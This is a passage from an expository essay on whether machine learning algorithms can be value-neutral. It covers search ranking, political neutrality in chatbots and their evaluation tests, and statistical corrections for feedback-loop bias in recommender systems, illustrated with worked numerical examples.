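- A digit is still the same digit if someone writes it slightly to the left.

LeCun and his colleagues therefore used a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors across the whole image. A detector covering 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 adjustable weights, and it can use the same 25 at 64 positions. Connecting every pixel separately to 64 units would take 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights. They explained that having fewer free parameters "increases the probability of correct generalization", which is the reasoning behind the guarantee from learning theory. Their main design choice had an epistemic motive, based partly on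 mathematics and partly on facts about handwriting.

Other choices did not follow from either. The natural measure of error is the number of digits the network misreads, but gradient descent can't use it because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves that number the same, so there is no slope to follow. LeCun and his colleagues minimised the squared error of the network's ten outputs instead. They also had to choose the function each unit applies to its inputs and the random numbers from which training starts. They had practical reasons for these choices, but other choices would have been just as defensible as ways of finding the truth.

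Sterkenburg concludes that judgements of this kind are unavoidable, and that people learn this more from looking closely at how engineers work than from general arguments about induction. He leaves open whether convenience counts as a value in the sense that interests Johnson. If it does, no practical learning algorithm is value-free, but this claim is less significant than it sounds, because by that standard a cook who uses the nearest saucepan also makes a value-laden choice. If only moral and political values count, the digit reader's learning step may contain none.

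A design choice made for convenience can still affect some people more than others. The developers reported that the network failed on some writing styles that were missing from the training data. Many Europeans write a 7 with a bar through it, so a network trained in Buffalo might misread their mail more often. The size of this difference could depend on the loss function or the design of the detectors, even if nobody considered Europeans when choosing either.

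Sterkenburg admits that his analysis fits modern systems less well. Today's networks have so many parameters that the classical guarantee gives engineers little information, and nobody fully understands why these networks generalise as well as they do. He also accepts that the learning step is hard to isolate. He treats the choice of loss function as part of stating the problem, but in the digit reader that choice was part of solving it. He does not try to answer the argument from inductive risk, which many philosophers consider the best argument against value-free science.

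### What makes one page more relevant than another?

Milo Phillips-Brown, another philosopher, also concludes that neutrality is usually impossible, but he uses a different argument. He defines neutrality in relation to a system's aim. A search engine that aims to show relevant pages is neutral only if values other than relevance play no role in how it ranks them. The same value can therefore make one system biased and not another. Giving weight to truth is a bias in a search engine that aims only at relevance, but not in one that aims at both relevance and truth.

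His argument is that relevance has several dimensions, and that the aim of showing relevant pages does not determine how much each one counts. Take two web pages about hurricanes. Suppose that one is more popular and the other more detailed, and that they score as follows:

| | Popularity | Detail | Score with equal weights | Score if detail counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page 1 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
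| Page 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

Page 1 ranks higher with equal weights, but page 2 does if detail counts for more. Equal weights are not neutral either, because the designers have to decide what counts as one dimension. If they split detail into length and depth and gave page 2 an 8 for both, three equal weights would put page 2 ahead.

Phillips-Brown accepts that the searcher's purpose sometimes fixes the weights, but not always. Someone writing a thesis on hurricanes, for example, needs detail. But a child who is curious about hurricanes, with no particular question in mind, has a purpose that favours neither page. Something other than relevance then has to decide the order, such as the company's costs or an opinion about what children ought to read.

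He thinks choosing at random doesn't restore neutrality, because one still has to decide what to choose among. Suppose a newspaper can interview one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one of the six names at random, there is a two-thirds chance that a Republican gets the interview. If it first tosses a coin to pick the party and then draws a name from that party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican a one-in-eight chance. No draw can give all the candidates equal chances and also give the two parties equal chances.

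Outside values can decide the ranking only where dimensions such as popularity and detail disagree. If page 1 were both more popular and more detailed, any sensible weighting would put it first. The conclusion is therefore more limited than "neutrality is impossible" may suggest.

Phillips-Brown uses a similar distinction to explain why people can still complain about bias. A value *overrides* relevance when it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. The European Commission accused Google of this in 2017 when it fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. A value *complements* relevance when it settles a question that relevance leaves open. Companies can avoid overriding relevance but not complementing it, so the only reasonable complaint about a complementing value is that it is the wrong one.

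*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* also takes it as settled that machine learning involves values, and examines which ones are legitimate. It proposes judging a system by whether it suits its purpose and the people who will use it. One of its examples is a recruitment tool that scores the emotional tone of applicants' CVs. The tool rates "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and a plain statement of interest in a job as neutral. It might measure tone accurately and still be a bad way to choose staff, especially if people from some cultures are less inclined to praise themselves.

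Phillips-Brown's argument doesn't apply to systems whose aim has only one dimension. The recommender in the two-film example aimed only to show the film viewers were more likely to enjoy. It needed no outside values to guide it, yet it left film B with an estimate 20 points too low. A system can therefore be neutral in his sense and still add skew. Real feeds rarely have such a simple aim. X's feed predicts several kinds of reaction to a post, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind.

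### Can a chatbot be politically neutral?

Political balance can also mean several things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the government should tax wealth, which 70% of the public favour. The chatbot could give each side half of its answer, give supporters 70%, or give the most space to the arguments with the best evidence. People could reasonably call any of these different answers neutral. An answer that is balanced between Democrats and Republicans may also leave out views that are common in Europe.

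*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that true political neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable. What counts as neutral is subjective, and bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and people's interactions with the model. But the paper follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and proposes eight techniques for approximating it. They work at three levels: a single answer, all the answers from one system, and all the AI models in use. These levels can conflict. If half of the available models leaned left and half leaned right, the models as a whole might be balanced, but that would be little help to someone who used only one.

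In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set two requirements for the language models federal agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The first means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The second means being nonpartisan, and under it developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance on applying the requirements in December 2025. The government was still putting them into effect in October 2026, when the Pentagon's head of contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo about them, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

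The order's two requirements can conflict, because when one party's claim is false, an accurate answer will favour the other party. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideology that models should not favour, and picking that example was itself a political choice.

A ban on intentional bias also does not cover much of what can go wrong in training. In the earlier example of preference training, 55% of raters preferred an answer, and the model learned to give it 88% of the time. If that answer had been political, the model would have had a strong political lean that no developer intended.

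Developers test models for political lean by comparing their answers. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Another model grades whether the two responses show similar quality and effort. The test also records whether the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a test that uses both neutral and politically slanted questions on the same topics. Its checks include whether the model presents political opinions as its own, covers only one side or amplifies the user's slant.

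Comparing answers pair by pair is better than looking for an overall lean. If a model wrote better essays for the left on 50 topics and for the right on another 50, its average lean could be zero even though it treated no topic evenly. But the judging model may have its own lean, and equal quality is the wrong goal for some pairs, so someone has to decide which questions have two sides before anyone can measure even-handedness. Asking for essays for and against a carbon tax seems reasonable, but a test that asked for equally persuasive essays on whether the Holocaust happened would penalise a model for being truthful.

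## Can the bias be corrected, and would the algorithm then be neutral?

Even if every learning algorithm involves some value judgement, developers can still try to remove the skew that a feedback loop adds. Many recommenders already include corrections. Stinson mentions weighting items by how recent or popular they are, and promoting new releases. Corrections can change what the system shows people or what it infers from their responses.

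### Showing items that are not in the lead

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing some items that the model does not rank highest. In the two-film example, film B's estimate stayed at 40% because the system had stopped showing it. If the system picked one of the two films at random for 5% of its showings, B would get about 25 more viewers over 1,000 showings. About 15 of them would like it, which would raise its estimate to 17/30, or 57%.

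If only 40% of viewers would like B, those 25 showings would satisfy about five fewer people than showing A would have. Chen and colleagues say that completely random recommendations are the most reliable way to break the loop, but that companies limit them to a small share of traffic because they annoy users and lose the platform money. In a large catalogue, that share gives each item very few random showings. If a service with 100,000 films made 1% of a million showings random, each film would get an average of 0.1 random showings.

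Exploration can take fewer showings if the system concentrates on items with little data. A method called upper confidence bound ranks each item by its estimate plus a bonus that shrinks as data on that item accumulates. If the bonus is two standard errors, then after 100 more showings of A, its score would be about 61% + 10% and B's would be 40% + 44%, so B would rank first. The system would actually return to B sooner, after about 20 more showings of A.

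Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, explain why companies find it hard to see the benefit of exploration. Ordinary experiments compare users who get exploration with users who don't, and often find that it leaves engagement unchanged or lowers it. The group with exploration is worse off straight away because its recommendations are less certain. But when exploration discovers a good video, both groups can watch it.

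On a short-video platform with billions of users, Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group of users had its own set. In one group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received a certain number of positive responses, it had to compete without this help. Over the next three months, 48% more videos passed 10,000 further positive responses than in the control group, and 54% more passed 10 million, so the reserved places had helped find major hits as well as minor ones. The number of early successes also grew faster in this group, because its creators made more videos that found an audience.

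The evidence that users benefit is less direct. In a separate four-week experiment, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users, and they concluded that a larger pool of discoverable videos improves users' experience in the long run. The system also filled the reserved places with new videos that resembled what users had already watched, and the usual model ranked them, so a video unlike anything popular could still have reached few viewers.

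### Reweighting by the chance of being shown

Developers can also correct the calculation instead of the recommendations. Reweighting gives a response more weight if the system was unlikely to collect it. Suppose half of a service's 1,000 viewers are fans of a genre. A new film in that genre would please 80% of the fans and 20% of the others, but the system shows it mostly to fans.

| | Fans | Others | All viewers |
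|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would like the film | 400 | 100 | 500 (50%) |
| See the film | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| See it and like it | 360 | 10 | 370 (74% of those who see it) |
| Chance of being shown it | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Likes divided by that chance | 400 | 100 | 500 (50%) |

The raw figure of 74% is much too high for the whole audience. Dividing each group's likes by its chance of being shown the film recovers the true figure:

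estimated share = (360/0.9 + 10/0.1) / 1,000 = 50%

Each like from the second group counts as ten, because the system showed the film to only one in ten people in that group. A model that estimated each group separately would give the right figures, 80% and 20%, without reweighting. The correction matters when a model pools groups that saw the film at different rates.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted this method from research on medical treatments, where patients who receive a drug may differ from those who do not. They tested it on a complete table of film ratings, revealing about 5% of them, with low ratings less likely to appear. They then compared two deliberately faulty models that made the same number of mistakes. Both wrongly predicted five stars for some films, but one did so for films that users would have given one star and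 the other for films that users would have given four.

The first model was clearly worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. The usual calculation, which uses only the revealed ratings, put the errors at 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse model looked much better. Reweighting gave the correct figures on average. (Schnabel and colleagues had set the chances themselves, so they knew exactly what to divide by.)

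Developers of real platforms know these chances only when their own systems select at random what to show. When users choose for themselves, developers have to estimate the chances, and any errors carry over into the result. If a developer thought that the second group had a 20% chance of seeing the film, rather than the true 10%, the result would be 45%. Chen and colleagues describe checking such estimates in complicated settings as an open problem.

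Reweighting also makes results less stable. Suppose the system showed the film to only 1% of the second group, or five people. Each like from them would count as 100 likes. If none of the five liked the film, which would happen about a third of the time, the estimate would be 40%. One like would give 50%, and two would give 60%.

Doubly robust estimation combines reweighting with a model's prediction for everyone, and it is unreliable only if both the prediction and the chances used for reweighting are wrong. Suppose a model predicts that 30% of the second group would like the film. That means 150 likes in the whole group and 15 among the 50 people who saw it. Only 10 of them liked it, so the prediction was five too high. Dividing five by 0.1, the chance of seeing the film, gives 50, and subtracting that from 150 gives the right answer, 100. If the prediction had been right and the chance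 wrong, there would have been no error to scale up, and the answer would still have been 100.

Reweighting fails for anyone who had no chance of being shown the film. If the system showed it only to fans, the formula would give 400/1,000 = 40%, whether the other 500 people would have loved the film or hated it. A recommender that always shows its top choice never shows any other item, so it has to explore by sometimes showing other items before reweighting can help.

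### Discounting popularity

A cruder correction lowers the scores of popular items, but an item may be popular because it is good. Suppose one film has 900 likes from 1,000 viewers and another has 900 likes from 9,000. A penalty based on the number of likes lowers both scores equally, although 90% of viewers liked the first film and only 10% liked the second.

A method called calibrated popularity tries to match recommendations to each user's own taste for popular items. Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, tested it on the film service of the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2. The method sorts films into popular, middling and obscure, and looks for the list with the highest value of

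(1 − λ) × predicted relevance − λ × mismatch

The mismatch measures how much the list's mix of the three kinds differs from the mix in the user's history. Klimashevskaia and colleagues set λ (lambda) at 0.9, which gives the mismatch a lot of weight. If half the films someone had watched were obscure, a list of only hits would score badly, and the system would replace some of them.

But if the service has only ever offered someone hits, their history will be full of hits, and calibration will keep their recommendations that way.

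The experiment ran from December 2022 to March 2023, with more than 10,000 users in each group. The control group kept the service's usual collaborative filtering. Researchers commonly count the top 20% of items as popular, but when the team tried this definition in a trial run, most users counted as lovers of popular films and fewer than 30% of the test group got different recommendations, so the team used stricter definitions. In the third period, it replaced popular films with less popular ones picked at random, ignoring their predicted relevance.

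| Period | Version of the correction | Click rate, usual system | Click rate, corrected system | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December to January | Top 5% count as popular | 24.87% | 25.18% | +1.25% |
| January to February | Top 2.5% count as popular | 18.91% | 18.12% | −4.18% |
| March | Random replacements | 22.59% | 23.10% | +2.25% |

Klimashevskaia and colleagues conclude that a service can promote less popular films without losing users' interest. Only the March difference was statistically significant, so the study is stronger evidence that the correction need not reduce clicks much than that it increases them. In March, random films also did at least as well as carefully chosen ones, which raises doubts about the method. Klimashevskaia and colleagues suggest that users may simply have been curious about unfamiliar titles. In *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test*,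 Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues (2024) found that less familiar music gave listeners a feeling of discovery, which could make them more satisfied. It is unclear whether curiosity would keep people clicking for years.

The correction did not increase the number of different films recommended. In the first period, the recommendations showed the test group 2,682 different films and the control group 3,038, perhaps because the test group scrolled less. The test group still watched 2,884 different films, compared with 2,545 for the control group. That is about 200 more than its recommendations contained, so some of the viewing must have come from elsewhere on the service.

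### More varied neighbours

Another correction changes which similar users a collaborative filtering system relies on. Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin, in *Probabilistic Neighborhood Selection in Collaborative Filtering Systems*, propose drawing these "neighbours" partly at random. Suppose a system needs two neighbours for Ben and has four candidates, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The standard method always uses the first two. In one version of the new method, each candidate's chance of being drawn first is proportional to their similarity, so the chances are 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%. The less similar users are sometimes chosen, and they may have seen films that Ben's closest matches haven't.

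One might expect this to make predictions less accurate, but it can have the opposite effect. Very similar neighbours tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their ratings removes less of the error. If each of *k* neighbours' ratings has an error with variance *v*, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, then

variance of the average error = *v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

With 20 neighbours, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.525. More varied neighbours might each be a worse guide, with a variance of 1.5, but have a correlation of only 0.2, which would lower the variance of the average to 0.36. If the neighbours are too different from Ben, however, their average will be consistently too high or too low, and adding more of them will not help.

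Adamopoulos and Tuzhilin tested many versions of the method on two sets of film ratings and one set of Amazon food reviews, and report that it was more accurate than the standard method. Their later conference paper, *On over-specialization and concentration bias of recommendations* (2014), reports that the recommendations also covered more items and were more diverse. Stinson cites this paper as offering a successful remedy for both over-specialization and popularity bias. It is a good example of how changing only the learning rule can change a skew. But these tests used ratings that people had already given, so they do not show what would happen after several rounds of retraining. The method also leaves the cold-start problem unsolved.

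### How researchers test corrections

Most tests of corrections for popularity bias use fixed data and never update the model. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which this was true of 115 of 127 studies. Such tests can miss corrections that work at first but fail later, which happened in simulations of repeated retraining that they also mention.

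They searched for studies that tested a correction either in a simulation with several rounds or on live users. Of 347 papers, 24 qualified. Fourteen used only simulations, seven only live experiments, and three used both.

The studies also differed in what they measured. Thirteen measured only performance, such as how often people clicked, four measured only fairness, and seven measured both. Of the ten with a live experiment, seven measured only performance, including the one at TV 2. More clicks help a company, but they do not show that the bias has shrunk. The studies had no shared simulator, so it is hard to say which correction works best.

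The review searched only a few databases and may have missed relevant work. Its figures still suggest that there is little evidence from live users about whether corrections make recommendations fairer.

### What a successful correction shows

Stinson argues that corrections are "needed precisely because the algorithms are biased". She adds that developers can correct only the biases they know about, and that false claims of neutrality discourage the research that would find them.

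The need for a correction does not always mean that the algorithm is at fault. The pollster who counted each young person's answer twice also corrected a result, but that does not make averaging a biased procedure. A recommender differs from the pollster because it decided whom to ask. The raw figure in the 1,000-viewer example was 74% because the system had shown the film mostly to fans and its learning step did not adjust for this. Selection and averaging together added a skew that was not in the viewers' tastes. Stinson's argument therefore works against uncorrected algorithms that learn from their own recommendations, but it does not show that every learning algorithm is biased.

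A defender of neutrality can reply that a well-specified learner accounts for how its data arose. The procedure that divides by 0.9 and 0.1 is also a learning algorithm, and it gets the right answer. On this view, Stinson has found a fault in one poor algorithm, not in learning itself. Nasraoui and Shafto similarly recommend modelling why data are missing, including people's reasons for responding. For example, a disappointed customer may be especially keen to leave a rating.

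This reply shows that learning from feedback does not have to produce a lasting skew. But its claim that good learning algorithms need not be biased is weaker than LeCun's claim that learning algorithms are not biased. If one algorithm gives 74% and another gives 50% from the same records, the choice of algorithm affects the bias, which is much of what Stinson wanted to establish.

A well-specified learner may also need information that its records do not contain. Suppose 100 people watch a film and 30 of them rate it, all favourably. Perhaps all 100 liked it and only 30% of viewers leave ratings, or perhaps only 30 liked it and viewers who dislike a film never rate it. Both cases would produce the same records. More ratings of the same kind could not show which is true, so the developer would have to ask some of the 70 people who left no rating.

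If people had no chance of seeing an item, the learner has to change what it shows them to correct the bias. Anyone who defends the algorithm's neutrality by appealing to this kind of exploration must therefore count the choice of what to show as part of the learning algorithm. They cannot also use the narrower defence that the algorithm is only the step from data to model.

### What should the correction aim at?

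Anyone correcting a bias has to choose a target, because the data do not determine one. The formula that Schnabel and colleagues use gives equal weight to every combination of user and item. According to Chen and colleagues, researchers often simply assume that this is the ideal. For the film with 1,000 potential viewers, the formula gives 50%, which is right for a broadcaster that plans to show the film to all of them. A cinema that expects nine fans for every other customer should use the "biased" average of 74%, because the corrected figure would be too low for its audience.

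Group size raises a similar question. If there were 900 fans and 100 other viewers, 74% of all viewers would like the film, but the average of the two groups' figures would still be 50%. Someone who wanted the groups to count equally regardless of size, as in the fairer placing of the two clinics, would aim for 50%.

Even perfect estimates do not determine what a system should show. Suppose a service knows for certain that 60% of viewers would like one film and 55% would like another. It could divide 1,000 showings in several ways:

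| Aim | Showings of the first film | Showings of the second film | Satisfied viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfy as many viewers as possible | 1,000 | 0 | 600 |
| Show each film in proportion to its appeal | 522 | 478 | 576 |
| Show both films equally often | 500 | 500 | 575 |

A system could carry out any of these policies exactly, and so add no skew relative to its aim. It would still not be neutral about values, because someone would have had to decide how many satisfied viewers to give up for the sake of the second film's makers. An aim such as "recommend good films" does not settle that, much as "relevance" did not settle which page about hurricanes to rank first. Giving the second film 478 showings instead of none would leave about 24 fewer viewers satisfied. Its makers might well think that fair, though the first film's makers might not.
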